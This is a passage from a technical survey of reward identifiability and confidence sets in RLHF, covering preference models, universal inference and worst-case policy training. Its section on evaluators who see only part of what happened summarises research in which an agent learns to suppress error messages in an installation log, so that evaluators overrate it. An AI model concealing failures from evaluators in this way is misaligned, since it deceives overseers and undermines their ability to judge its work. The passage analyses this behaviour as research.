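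$$P(\text{clip 1} \succ \text{clip 2}) = \sigma\big(\text{regret}_2 - \text{regret}_1\big), \qquad \text{regret} = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big].$$

Here $V^*(s)$ is the total future reward that an optimal agent expects from situation $s$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ is the total if it first takes action $a$. Suppose every step in a maze gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the exit. One clip shows two steps towards the exit and another two steps away from it. Both have a partial return of −2, so the usual rule predicts that each clip gets 50% of choices. The first clip has a regret of 0 and the second a regret of 4, so the regret rule predicts that 98% of choices favour the first.

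The usual rule can leave the goal of the task undetermined. If all clips have the same length, adding 2 points to the reward of every step changes no preference. In the maze, however, it changes the reward per step from −1 to +1, and the best policy is then to stay away from the exit forever. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons of fragments determine the reward of every possible step, but their theorem allows fragments of unequal length. The constant then no longer cancels, because a clip with one more step gains 2 points more. The theorem also assumes that the discount factor $\gamma$ is known. For single-step clips, the usual rule does not depend on $\gamma$, although $\gamma$ can determine which policy is best.

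Knox and colleagues prove that the regret rule avoids these problems. Optimal clips have zero regret and all others have more, so with unlimited comparisons of every possible pair, the top-ranked clips show which actions are optimal. The recovered reward has the same optimal policies as the true one but may otherwise differ from it. The result also requires people who can recognise optimal behaviour.

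If the analyst does not know which rule people follow, different pairs of rule and reward can explain the same preferences. People who choose by regret under a reward $r$ produce the same preferences as people who choose by partial return under the reward $Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$, the optimal advantage. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when an analyst treats this advantage as the reward. With a perfect fit, the mistake does not make the policy worse, because the best action in every situation has an advantage of zero and all others are negative. With estimation error, a loop of actions can have a positive total, and an agent trained on that reward may go round the loop instead of finishing the task. The advantage also depends on the layout of the original maze, so I would not expect it to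 work as a reward in a different one.

For ordinary language-model data the distinction disappears. A response counts as a single step, so its advantage is $r(x,y)$ minus the highest reward available for that prompt, which is another per-prompt constant. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) likewise note in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that single-step decisions largely remove the differences between the rules. The differences return when agents work in many steps. In those tasks, the rule people follow isn't fixed either. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues could move their subjects towards either rule by training them, and in some settings by only rewording the question.

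Pooling comparisons from people with different tastes also hides information. If half the labelers prefer $a$ 73% of the time and the other half prefer $b$ 73% of the time, the pooled preference is 50%, the same as if every labeler were indifferent. Fang and colleagues report that pooled comparisons can reveal the rewards of two such groups in almost all cases if there are at least five items and people compare every pair. Most prompts in preference data have fewer than five responses.

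### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Comparisons can also leave the reward undetermined when people judge correctly from what they see but don't see everything. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) considers an agent that installs software while the evaluator reads only a log. The agent can add a command that suppresses error messages. A successful installation produces the same log with or without the command, so the evaluator's preference depends on an average of the rewards in the two cases, weighted by how likely the evaluator thinks each one is.

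Suppose the evaluator thinks that 10% of successful logs come from runs with suppressed errors, and values success at 5 whether or not errors were suppressed. A reward of 4 for normal success and 14 for success with suppressed errors has the same average, $0.9 \times 4 + 0.1 \times 14 = 5$, so it produces the same preferences. A policy trained on this second reward would learn to suppress errors.

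Lang and colleagues give the exact extent of the ambiguity. Write $G$ for the true total reward of each possible course of events, and let the matrix $\mathbf{B}$ hold the evaluator's beliefs about what happened, given each possible log. Preferences depend on $G$ only through $\mathbf{B}G$. The data therefore determine $G$ up to a constant and up to any change $G'$ that satisfies

$$\mathbf{B}G' = 0$$

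and that some reward on individual situations could produce. In a second example, in which a detailed log costs the evaluator time, the only such change is zero and the preferences do determine $G$. Small errors in the assumed beliefs then cause only small errors in $G$.

All this assumes that the analyst knows the evaluator's beliefs and uses them in the fit. Standard training ignores those beliefs and learns how good each course of events looks to the evaluator. Lang and colleagues prove that, if each course of events always produces the same log, a policy that looks best but isn't must make evaluators overrate it more than they would the truly best policy, give up real reward to avoid being underrated, or both. In four simulated settings, standard training never found the best policy. Training with the correct beliefs found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those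 successes to luck because the reward was still ambiguous.

The ambiguities can now be put in rough order of harm:

| What the comparisons leave open | Effect on the best policy | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Constant per prompt | none | a shared zero point, if anyone needs one |
| Reward moved between steps | none in the same environment | comparisons of partial sequences |
| Scale | same ranking, different distance from the reference policy | ratings against fixed standards |
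| Rule by which people choose | none for single responses, possible for long tasks | tests on tasks with known rewards |
| Constant per step | can reverse the goal if tasks vary in length | clips of unequal length |
| Reward of unlinked responses | any such response may be best | comparisons that link them |
| Events hidden from evaluators | can favour concealment | showing evaluators the full record |

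The order of the last two is a judgement call. I put hidden events last because a developer can list the responses that nobody compared but may not know what the evaluators failed to see.

### When the features are themselves fitted

Theorems about linear rewards usually assume most of these problems away. Latham and Moharrami, for example, take a fixed list of features $\phi$ and require the matrix

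$$\Sigma = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta\Delta^{\top}\big], \qquad \Delta = \phi(x,y) - \phi(x,y'),$$

to have full rank, which means that the feature differences vary in every direction. The condition fails if, say, the difference in length is always exactly twice the difference in politeness. Weights of 0.5 on length and 0 on politeness then predict the same preferences as weights of 0 and 1, although the two rewards disagree about a response that is longer and no more polite. Liu and colleagues add that a feature with the same value for every response needs a normalisation.

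With a frozen language model, an analyst can at least check the rank. Latham and Moharrami warn that their error bound does not automatically extend to neural reward models trained as a whole. There are two reasons.

The weights lose their meaning. For any invertible matrix $A$,

$$\eta^{\top}\phi(x,y) = \big(A^{-\top}\eta\big)^{\top}\big(A\,\phi(x,y)\big),$$

so a network can transform its features and undo the change in its last layer without affecting any reward. Take features $u$ and $v$ and the reward $u + v$, which has two non-zero weights. A network that computes $u+v$ and $u-v$ instead represents the same reward with weights 1 and 0. A likelihood-ratio set asks which weights are zero, and for fitted features that question has no unique answer. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) shows how much it takes to do better. The paper assumes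 that the data come from several environments that differ only in features irrelevant to the reward, among other conditions, and even then it identifies the relevant features only up to an invertible transformation.

Unlike the first problem, the second affects the reward function itself, because two networks can agree on the whole support of the data and disagree elsewhere. Suppose every response in the data has fewer than 500 words. Network 1 gives a response 0.2 points per hundred words, and network 2 does the same but stops counting at 500 words. They give identical rewards to every response in the data, but a response of 2,000 words gets 4 points from network 1 and 1 point from network 2.

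Both networks pass the rank check, since each has a single feature that varies across the data. But full rank guarantees a unique reward only among rewards built on the same features, and the two networks use different features. Fixing the zero point and the scale doesn't separate them either. Only comparisons of responses longer than 500 words could separate them.

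## Theory: whether coverage holds when the reward is not unique

A confidence set can keep its coverage even if no amount of data would determine the reward. The two networks in the last example give every recorded preference the same probability, so a rule based only on the likelihood must keep both or drop both. The threshold is harder to set. If features are redundant, basing the threshold on the number of weights makes it too high and the set larger than necessary. The chi-square threshold is too low for a neural network with redundant units, so the set excludes the truth too often. Universal inference avoids the chi-square threshold, but it needs more data and still assumes that the model family contains the process that produced the preferences.

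### Rewards that fit equally well

Suppose an analyst keeps every reward function whose log-likelihood is within a margin $c$ of the highest:

$$C = \big\{\, r : \ell(r) \ge \sup_{r'} \ell(r') - c \,\big\}.$$

All rewards in the identified set imply the same preference probabilities on the support, so they have the same $\ell$, and $C$ contains either all of them or none. If $C$ contains the true reward in 95% of datasets, it also contains every other reward in the identified set in those datasets.

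However, the set can be unbounded. In the prompt with three responses, suppose people compared only $a$ and $b$, and $a$ won 73 of 100 comparisons. The 95% set then limits $r(a) - r(b)$ to between about 0.57 and 1.45 but does not limit $r(c)$.

No valid method can avoid unbounded intervals for $r(c)$. The data have the same distribution whatever $r(c)$ is, so a method that reported bounded intervals would report the same ones, equally often, whether the true value was 0 or a million, and hardly any of them would contain a million. Gautier, Rose and Tsybakov (2011), in *High-Dimensional Instrumental Variables Regression and Confidence Sets*, similarly note that, for a regression method economists use to estimate causal effects, confidence sets that stay valid without identification must sometimes have infinite volume.

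A bounded interval for $r(c)$ must therefore come from an assumption. Suppose a Bayesian analyst sets $r(b) = 0$ and gives $r(c)$ a standard normal prior, independent of the prior for $r(a)$. The comparisons of $a$ and $b$ don't change the prior for $r(c)$, so its central 95% posterior interval is −1.96 to 1.96 in every dataset. This interval has 100% coverage if the true $r(c)$ is 1 and 0% coverage if the true $r(c)$ is 5.

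Chen, Christensen and Tamer (2016), in *Monte Carlo Confidence Sets for Identified Sets*, avoid this problem by using the likelihoods of the posterior draws instead of their parameter values. They compute the log-likelihood of each draw and find the level that 95% of the draws exceed. Their set contains every parameter vector above that level, whether or not it was among the draws. In regular models, this set covers the whole identified set with the stated probability in large samples.

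When a confidence set lists models instead of individual rewards, several models can contain the true reward, and 95% coverage for each does not guarantee 95% coverage for all of them together. Suppose people care only about the total number of words, and a developer records four counts: words in lists, words outside lists, technical words and non-technical words. The first two counts add up to the total, and so do the last two, so a model using either pair contains the true reward. But the two models also contain different false rewards, so their best fits differ and a test can reject one and keep the other. Each model stays in the likelihood-ratio set 95% of the time, but the chance that both stay is only guaranteed to be at least 90%.

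### Counting ranks instead of weights

Suppose a developer records the length of each response in words, in pages of 500 words, and in minutes of reading at 250 words a minute. The full model uses correctness and all three lengths, and the candidate uses correctness alone, which sets three weights to zero. The three lengths are multiples of one another, so together they can fit noise in only one direction. $\Lambda$ therefore has one degree of freedom, and the correct threshold is 3.84. Counting the three zero weights as three degrees of freedom would wrongly give 7.81.

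Lewis and Battey build this correction into their test. Its degrees of freedom are

$$\operatorname{rank}(\text{full model}) - \operatorname{rank}(\text{candidate}),$$

where the rank is the number of directions in which a model's features vary independently. For preferences, the relevant features are the differences within each pair.

With the threshold of 7.81, a true candidate stays in the set 99.5% of the time instead of 95%, but false candidates are harder to reject. If length does matter and the omitted signal is 10, the correct threshold rejects the candidate about 89% of the time and the higher one about 64%.

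A threshold based on the number of weights can be too high but never too low, because removing $k$ features lowers the rank by at most $k$. So when the reward is linear in fixed features, non-uniqueness alone does not cause undercoverage in large samples.

A rank difference of zero means two models are the same model under different names. For example, "correctness and words" and "correctness and pages" have identical likelihoods in every dataset, so they should share one entry on the list. A feature that depends only on the prompt, such as its topic, has a difference of zero in every pair, so it adds nothing to the rank.

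Two nearly redundant features, with a correlation of 0.999 for example, still count as two because they give the model two directions for fitting noise, even though the data barely separate their weights. In non-linear models, the number of such directions can be hard to work out. Chen and colleagues treat it as unknown, though typically no larger than the number of parameters, and use posterior draws to compute the threshold without it.

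### Redundant units in a neural network

A hidden unit in a simple network computes $b\tanh(ax + c)$ from an input $x$. If $b = 0$, the unit has no effect, so $a$ and $c$ can take any values. This differs from recording a length in three units of measurement, because each choice of $a$ and $c$ gives the network a different shape for fitting noise once $b$ is nonzero.

Fukumizu (2003), in *Likelihood ratio of unidentifiable models and multilayer neural networks*, shows what this does to the likelihood ratio. If the network has at least one unit more than the true function needs, then for every number $M$,

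$$P(\Lambda > M) \to 1,$$

where $\Lambda$ compares the fitted network with the true function. Any fixed threshold therefore excludes the true function with probability tending to 1. The same happens in a test of the smaller network, if that network contains the true function and has no spare units of its own.

This is because a very large $a$ turns tanh into a step, which can separate a small group of inputs from the rest. Different groups give nearly independent chances to fit noise, and the network uses the best one. A spare unit has three weights, so the usual threshold is 7.81. If the unit offered 100 independent chances, a nominal 95% set would contain the truth about 59% of the time. With 1,000 chances, it would contain the truth less than 1% of the time.

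With two spare units, one step can cancel another and leave a bump over any short interval. Fukumizu proves that $\Lambda$ then reaches at least the order of $\log n$ with positive probability. But $\log n$ only doubles between a thousand observations and a million, so we cannot tell from the theorem how poor coverage would be for a given dataset.

This inflation affects even a tiny network with unlimited data, so it is separate from the inflation caused by a large $p/n$. It does not affect a linear last layer on frozen features.

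Fukumizu's theorem covers yes-or-no outcomes, but only for networks with a single numerical input and no limit on the weights. It does not cover Bradley–Terry training, which uses the difference between two network outputs. The same mechanism probably applies there, because a steep unit could single out the few responses whose recorded wins were lucky. Limiting the weights can keep $\Lambda$ from growing without bound, but its distribution is still not chi-square.

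Mixture models, which describe data as coming from several groups, have the same difficulty. A group with a share of zero can have any parameters. Casa and Ferrari (2025), in *Confidence Set for Mixture Order Selection*, build a confidence set for the number of groups. They start from the number that BIC selects and keep every other number that does not fit significantly worse. Their thresholds come from a weighted sum of squared normal variables,

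$$\sum_i \lambda_i Z_i^2,$$

with weights $\lambda_i$ estimated from the data.

Their coverage theorem assumes that each number of groups has a unique best set of parameters. This is hard to justify for a model with too many groups, because the extra group could be empty or duplicate another. The assumption matters when BIC selects too many groups, because the confidence set then contains the true number only if the test does not reject it. BIC rarely selects too many groups in very large samples, so this is mainly a problem in moderate ones.

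### Universal inference

Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan (2019), in *Universal Inference*, found a threshold that does not depend on the shape of the model. Applied to preferences, their method has three steps:

1. Split the comparisons into two parts, $D_0$ and $D_1$.
2. Fit a reward $\hat r_1$ to $D_1$ by any method, including fine-tuning a whole network and stopping early.
3. Keep every reward $r$ whose log-likelihood on $D_0$ satisfies $\ell_0(r) \ge \ell_0(\hat r_1) - \log(1/\alpha)$.

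For a 95% set the margin is $\log 20 \approx 3.0$, however many parameters the model has.

The proof is short. Take one comparison in $D_0$. Let $p$ be the true probability that the first response wins and $q$ the probability according to $\hat r_1$. The likelihood ratio of $\hat r_1$ to the true reward is $q/p$ if the first response wins and $(1-q)/(1-p)$ if it loses. Its expected value is

$$p \cdot \frac{q}{p} + (1-p)\cdot\frac{1-q}{1-p} = 1.$$

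If $p = 0.73$ and $q = 0.60$, for example, the ratio is 0.82 in 73% of cases and 1.48 in the other 27%, which averages to 1. For independent comparisons the expected values multiply, so the ratio for the whole of $D_0$, called $T(r^*)$, also has an expected value of 1. A quantity that is never negative and averages 1 can exceed 20 at most one time in 20. This is Markov's inequality, and it gives

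$$P(r^* \text{ is not in the set}) = P\{T(r^*) > 1/\alpha\} \le \alpha.$$

The argument works for any sample size and does not require a unique reward. A poor $\hat r_1$ makes the set larger, but the set still has valid coverage. Equivalent rewards have the same $T$, so the set again contains all of them or none, and it is also unbounded off the support.

Checking a particular reward function takes one pass over $D_0$. Testing a class, such as all rewards linear in ten features, requires finding the highest likelihood any member attains on $D_0$, and the analyst rejects the class if even its best member falls short by more than 3.0. Network training may stop below this maximum, and the test could then reject a class that contains the true reward. Using an upper bound on the maximum instead would keep the test valid.

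For a large network, the set may be valid but uninformative. A network that can memorise every label in $D_0$ can reach a log-likelihood near zero, the highest possible value, so the set includes memorising networks along with the true reward. Wasserman and colleagues prove that the set shrinks at a good rate only for families that are not too large. The method is therefore more useful for small families, or for particular rewards that the developer fixed before looking at $D_0$.

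It also gives a way to choose the number of hidden units. The analyst tests one unit, then two, then three, and so on, stopping at the first class that the test does not reject. As with the likelihood-ratio set, no correction for the number of tests is needed, and the chance of rejecting the smallest true class is at most $\alpha$. Each test still requires the maximum likelihood or an upper bound on it.

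A sequential version suits a developer who collects preferences in batches. The developer computes the likelihood of each new batch under a reward fitted to the earlier ones, multiplies these likelihoods, and compares the product with each candidate's likelihood on all the data so far. The resulting sets, like those of Arnold and colleagues, are valid at every batch simultaneously. Every batch after the first contributes to the test and also improves the fitted reward for later batches.

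### How much wider the sets are

Dunn, Ramdas and colleagues (2021), in *Gaussian universal likelihood ratio testing*, measured the cost in a simple case, the estimation of $d$ unknown means from normal data. The classical 95% set is a ball with squared radius $q(0.05; d)/n$, where $q$ is the usual chi-square threshold. With an even split, the universal set is a ball with an expected squared radius of

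$$\frac{4\log(1/\alpha) + 4d}{n}.$$

The analyst can shrink the set by repeating the split many times and averaging $T$, since an average of quantities with expected value 1 also has expected value 1. The squared radius falls in proportion to $1/n$, so the ratio to the classical one shows roughly how many times as much data the universal method needs for a set of the same width. For a 95% set, the formulas of Dunn and colleagues give:

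| Parameters | Data needed with one split | Data needed with many splits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 times | 3.0 times |
| 10 | 2.8 times | 1.4 times |
| 100 | 3.3 times | 1.3 times |
| 4,096 | 3.9 times | 1.5 times |

Averaging requires fitting a new $\hat r_1$ for each split, which is practical for a last layer but not for a large network. A compromise is to fit one reward on each half and average the two results.

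The sets are wide because Markov's inequality gives a loose bound. With one unknown reward difference and an even split of the data, the actual coverage of a nominal 95% set is about 99.9% in large samples.

Dunn and colleagues report that when a hypothesis sets nearly all the parameters to zero, the test has the most power if more than half the data is used for the fit. This would apply when testing a reward with a few features against one with thousands. According to *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), Tse and Davison have studied ways to improve the method's power when a model has many parameters that are not of direct interest.

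The penalty may be modest in models where the chi-square threshold fails. Shi and Drton (2024), in *On universal inference in Gaussian mixture models*, prove that the split test detects departures of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log\log n}{n}},$$

the same rate as the classical likelihood ratio test. They note that this contradicts the usual belief that the method's flexibility costs a great deal of power. Nobody seems to have proved a similar result for reward models.

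### Covering one reward or every reward that fits

Economists distinguish between point coverage, where a confidence set contains the true parameter with 95% probability, and set coverage, where it contains the whole identified set with that probability. *Estimation and Confidence Regions for Parameter Sets in Econometric Models* (Chernozhukov, Hong and Tamer, 2007) developed a general framework for estimation and inference on identified sets. Its confidence sets keep every parameter that scores well enough on a criterion such as the likelihood, with a threshold chosen for set coverage (*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, 2020). Interest turned to point coverage after *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters* (Imbens and Manski, 2004) pointed out that researchers may only want to cover the one true value.

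For a likelihood-based set of complete reward functions, the two kinds of coverage are the same. They can differ when the analyst reports a single number that does not determine the likelihood. Suppose a developer asks 1,000 people to compare two responses, 800 answer, and 60% of those prefer the first. The share of all 1,000 who prefer the first could be between 48%, if everyone who skipped the question prefers the second, and 68%, if they all prefer the first. The corresponding difference in reward is between −0.08 and 0.75.

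Each end of this range has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. To cover the whole range, the analyst extends it by 1.96 standard errors on each side, to 45.3% and 70.7%. An extension of 1.645 standard errors, to 45.7% and 70.3%, is enough to cover the true share alone. The true share can be near only one end of a wide range, so only an error at that end can exclude it.

If nearly everyone answers, the range is narrow, the true share is close to both ends, and the shorter interval's coverage falls towards 90%. Imbens and Manski therefore let the multiplier rise from 1.645 to 1.96 as the range shrinks. Stoye (2007), in *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, found that their general result relies on an unstated assumption that the analyst can estimate a nuisance parameter unusually precisely. Stoye also analyses the problem without this assumption.

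The difference can matter much more for decisions than for the length of an interval. In an example from *Set coverage and robust policy* (Henry and Onatski, 2021), a planner can offer education to women, to men or to everyone. Half the population is talented, but the data cannot show whether that half is the men or the women. A planner who considers both possibilities makes the offer to everyone, which has a net benefit of zero either way. If the confidence set contains only the possibility that the women are talented, the planner makes the offer only to women and expects a benefit of $B/2$, but the result is $-B$ if the men are the talented half.

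A confidence set with 95% point coverage can omit at least one of the two possibilities up to 10% of the time. Henry and Onatski conclude that a planner who guards against the worst case needs set coverage. A developer who trains a policy to maximize its lowest value over a set of rewards faces a similar problem. Point coverage is enough if the developer only wants a guarantee about the one true reward. That reward is missing from the set at most 5% of the time, and whenever it is present, the policy's true value is at least as high as its lowest value over the set. Set coverage matters if the guarantee should hold for every reward that the data cannot rule out.

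### When the family is wrong

Suppose half the labelers prefer $a$ to $b$ and $b$ to $c$, by a reward difference of 3 each, while the other half are indifferent among all three. Each group follows the Bradley–Terry model, but the pooled preferences do not. In the pooled preferences, $a$ beats $b$ 73% of the time, and $b$ beats $c$ equally often. Under the Bradley–Terry model, those rates imply that $a$ beats $c$ 88% of the time, but the pooled figure is 75%.

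Because there is no true Bradley–Terry reward to cover, the natural target for a confidence set is the closest one, and which reward is closest depends on the comparisons the developer collects. In the closest reward, neighbouring responses differ by 0.98 if people compare only neighbours, and by 0.71 if they compare all three pairs equally often. In the average of the two groups' rewards, they differ by 1.5, so a set can cover the closest reward and still exclude the average.

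The ordinary likelihood-ratio set may not even cover the closest reward at the nominal level. Suppose every labeler judges ten pairs with the same feature difference, and any two judgements by the same labeler have a correlation of 0.11. The variance of the estimated weight is then about twice its value under the model, because $1 + 9 \times 0.11 \approx 2$. For a test of one weight, $\Lambda$ doubles on average and coverage falls from 95% to about 83%. An analyst can correct for this by estimating the variance from the differences between labelers instead of taking it from the model.

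*Robust Universal Inference For Misspecified Models* (2023) stresses that universal inference also loses its guarantee when the family is misspecified. Wasserman and colleagues prove that the set still covers the closest member in one exceptional case, when the family is convex, meaning it contains every mixture of its members. The Bradley–Terry family is not convex, as the example of the two groups of labelers shows.

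A universal set can keep its coverage even when the guarantee no longer applies. In the example with ten judgements per labeler, a universal set built by splitting the labelers evenly would still contain the target about 98.6% of the time in large samples. The method is conservative enough to maintain coverage there despite the doubled variance, but no theorem guarantees this in general.

Several modifications help with particular problems.

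**Correlated judgements.** *Universal Inference with Composite Likelihoods* (2020) extends the method to data for which the analyst knows only some marginal or conditional probabilities. For example, the analyst could average the log-likelihood ratios of each labeler's ten judgements, so that each labeler counts as one observation. If the model is right about each judgement separately and the labelers are independent, Hölder's inequality implies that the expected ratio is still at most 1, however correlated each labeler's judgements are. The same approach works for the 36 comparisons from one ranking. Averaging discards some information if the judgements are independent.

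**Powered likelihoods.** Wasserman and colleagues show that the method remains valid for a correct model if the analyst raises every likelihood to a power between 0 and 1. A power of one half doubles the margin from 3.0 to 6.0. Some statisticians recommend such powers to protect against misspecification, but they do not restore a general coverage guarantee.

**Tests of relative fit.** The analyst can apply the test of Kim and Ramdas to the log losses on $D_0$, with $\hat r_1$ as the only rival. If $\hat r_1$ belongs to the same family, its expected loss is at least as high as the closest reward's, so the test keeps the closest reward about 95% of the time in large samples.

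**Modelling the groups.** If the developer records who made each judgement, repeated judgements by the same labeler can reveal differences in taste. In the earlier example of two groups with opposite 73% preferences, two such judgements agree about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if everyone is indifferent. An analyst could use universal inference to test one group of labelers against two, and then two against three. The resulting model would have a separate reward for each group, and the developer would still have to decide how to combine them.

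None of these modifications helps with a shared bias that the Bradley–Terry model fits well, such as the habitual taste for familiar formats.

### A list that omits the truth

Suppose a developer has ten trained networks and wants to know which of them could be the true reward. If none of them is the true reward or equivalent to it on the support, every method of selecting a confidence set from the ten has zero coverage at every nominal level, even if it reports all ten.

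The developer can still rule out individual networks. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a universal test rejects a true reward at most 5% of the time, so rejecting a network is evidence against it whether or not the list contains a true reward. With 2,000 comparisons in $D_0$, the test rejects a network if its average log-likelihood is more than $3.0/2000 = 0.0015$ below that of $\hat r_1$. The set will be empty if $\hat r_1$ fits much better than all ten networks, but several false networks may survive if $\hat r_1$ is poor.

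A lowest-loss set avoids this problem because its target is the best network on the list, but *Model Class Selection* emphasises that this target depends on the training data.

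## Algorithms that already train policies on a set of reward functions

A developer can use a confidence set without reading it, by training a single policy to do reasonably well under every reward in the set. The usual approach builds a region $C$ of rewards around the fitted one and chooses the policy with the best worst case:

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{r \in C}\ \big\{ V_r(\pi) - V_r(\pi_0) \big\}.$$

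Here $V_r(\pi)$ is the average reward of policy $\pi$ under $r$, and $\pi_0$ is a baseline such as the reference policy. Subtracting the baseline's value removes the constant that comparisons cannot determine. The baseline scores zero under every reward, so the chosen policy's worst case is at least zero. The chosen policy is therefore at least as good as the baseline whenever the region contains the true reward.

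### An ellipsoid of weights

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, work this out for rewards that are linear in fixed features, $r(x,y) = \theta^{\top}\phi(x,y)$. Their region is

$$C = \big\{\theta : (\theta-\hat\theta)^{\top}(\Sigma_n+\lambda I)(\theta-\hat\theta) \le f^2 \big\}, \qquad \Sigma_n = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \Delta_i\Delta_i^{\top},$$

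where $\hat\theta$ is the fitted weight vector, $\Delta_i$ is the feature difference in pair $i$, and $\lambda$ is a small constant. This is an ellipsoid, narrow in directions where the compared responses differed a lot and wide in the others. People's choices determine its centre but not its shape.

The worst case over an ellipsoid has a closed form. If $\bar\phi_\pi$ is the average feature vector of the policy's responses and $v$ that of the baseline, it equals

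$$\hat\theta^{\top}(\bar\phi_\pi - v) \;-\; f\,\big\|\bar\phi_\pi - v\big\|_{(\Sigma_n+\lambda I)^{-1}},$$

the estimated improvement minus a penalty for relying on poorly estimated weights.

Suppose the fitted weights are 1.0 for correctness and 0.3 for length, with independent standard errors of 0.1 and 0.4. The standard error for length is larger because the responses in the data had similar lengths. A 95% ellipse for two weights extends 2.45 standard errors from its centre. Response A is one unit more correct than the baseline. Response B is as correct as A and two units longer.

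| | Estimated improvement | Standard error | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| B | 1.6 | 0.81 | −0.37 |

B scores higher under the fitted reward, but A scores higher in the worst case. Choosing A gains 0.6 if the true weight on length is −0.3 and loses 0.6 if the weight is 0.3, as estimated.

When the ellipsoid contains the true weights, the loss relative to the best policy $\pi^*$ is at most

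$$2f\,\big\|\bar\phi_{\pi^*} - v\big\|_{(\Sigma_n+\lambda I)^{-1}}.$$

The best policy's worst case is at most this far below its true value. The chosen policy's worst case is at least as high as the best policy's, and its true value is at least as high as its worst case. So the comparisons only need to be informative about the best policy's responses. They can leave bad responses poorly estimated, because the penalty steers the policy away from them. Zhu and colleagues also construct a problem with four possible responses in which a policy that maximises the fitted reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons the developer collects, while the cautious policy's loss shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$.

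Latham and Moharrami use the same ellipsoid to bound the error in a policy's average reward. If the ellipsoid contains the true weights, the bound holds for every policy at once, including one that the developer chose after looking at the data. The bound applies to the average over prompts, not to each prompt.

To make the weights unique, Zhu and colleagues require them to sum to zero and to have length at most $B$. The sum-to-zero condition suits the original Bradley–Terry model, in which every item has its own weight. It is restrictive with named features, because if the only features were correctness and length, one weight would have to be the negative of the other. The limit $B$ matters when the comparisons don't vary in some direction, for example when nobody compared a particular response. The ellipsoid's half-width in that direction never falls below a fixed multiple of $B$, so the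 worst case there reflects the analyst's limit rather than the data.

The baseline vector $v$ also affects how uncertain the rewards look. Suppose two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0), so that comparing them provides information only about the second weight. If $v$ is zero, both rewards include the unknown first weight and look extremely uncertain when $\lambda$ is small. If $v$ is the second response's feature vector, the first weight cancels, and the first response's reward relative to the second is well estimated. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as $v$.

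The analysis also covers the InstructGPT practice of splitting each ranking into pairs. The sample size in the bound is the number of rankings, so pairs from the same ranking don't count as independent evidence. Fitting the likelihood of whole rankings would be more precise in large samples than splitting them into pairs.

Zhu and colleagues say the algorithm may not be directly implementable for neural reward models, and point to the usual penalty for moving away from the reference policy as a substitute. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, come closer to the ellipsoid. They train a reward model that compresses each response into a short vector, and penalise responses whose vectors lie far from those of the language model before reinforcement learning. The distance accounts for how much the original model's vectors vary in each direction.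 Miao and colleagues show that this penalty is equivalent to a worst-case objective in the compressed space. But the penalty measures how unusual a response is for the original model, so it can be small even for a response unlike any that people compared.

### Likelihood regions for more general rewards

The ellipsoid's radius depends heavily on how predictable choices can be. In the bound of Zhu and colleagues, the radius grows in proportion to $\kappa$, the largest possible value of $1/\{p(1-p)\}$, where $p$ is a preference probability. If reward differences can reach 5, $\kappa$ is about 150.

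*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) reduces this factor to $\sqrt\kappa$, or about 12. It encloses a region of weights whose log-likelihood is close to the maximum in an ellipsoid. The log-likelihood curves by at least $1/\kappa$ per comparison, so a limit on the drop in log-likelihood limits the squared distance from the maximizing weights in proportion to $\kappa$, and the distance in proportion to $\sqrt\kappa$. The ellipsoids are also valid for all rounds of comparisons simultaneously.

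A likelihood region does not require linear features. For a fixed list of $N$ reward functions that includes the true one, the argument behind universal inference works without splitting the data. For each listed reward, the probability that its likelihood exceeds the true reward's by a factor of more than $N/0.05$ is at most $0.05/N$, so the probability that this happens for any reward on the list is at most 5%. Keeping every reward whose log-likelihood is within $\log(N/0.05)$ of the highest on the list therefore gives a set that contains the true reward with probability at least 95%. For 1,000 rewards, the margin is 9.9.

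Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, extend this to infinite classes, such as all the rewards that a network can represent. They replace $N$ by a covering number, which counts how many functions it takes to approximate the whole class closely. If all rewards lie between $-S$ and $S$, their margin after $t$ comparisons is

$$\frac52 + 60(2S+1)\log\frac{N\,(e+\log(1+t))}{\delta},$$

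where $\delta$ is the allowed probability of missing the true reward. With $N = 1{,}000$, $S = 1$, $t = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this is about 2,230, or 0.22 per comparison. A reward that rates all responses alike would leave the region only if the fitted reward averaged better than −0.47 per comparison. That requires choices about as lopsided as 82 to 18 on every pair. The region is valid, but it would exclude very little in most preference datasets.

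Both papers use their regions to decide what to compare next, which calls for optimism rather than caution. Ben Yahmed and colleagues pick two responses with high estimated rewards whose difference in reward varies a lot across the region. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues draw a random reward from a distribution shaped like the ellipsoid, train a policy on it, and ask people to compare its behaviour with the previous policy's. A developer could in principle use the same regions for worst-case training, but the worst case has no closed form for a network.

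### Sets built from predicted preferences

*LatentCP-DPO* (November 2026) avoids the network's weights altogether. It builds a set for the relative rewards of the responses to one prompt, in four steps:

1. Fit a first policy to part of the preference data. Its probabilities imply a preference probability for each pair.
2. On a separate calibration sample, find how low a probability this policy gives to the choices people actually made. Set a cutoff such that a new choice falls below it at most a fraction $\gamma$ of the time.
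3. For a new pair, list the outcomes above the cutoff. If the cutoff is 12%, a pair predicted at 90 to 10 has one possible winner, and a pair predicted at 73 to 27 has two.
4. Keep all relative rewards under which the listed outcomes have a total probability of at least $1 - \gamma/\alpha$.

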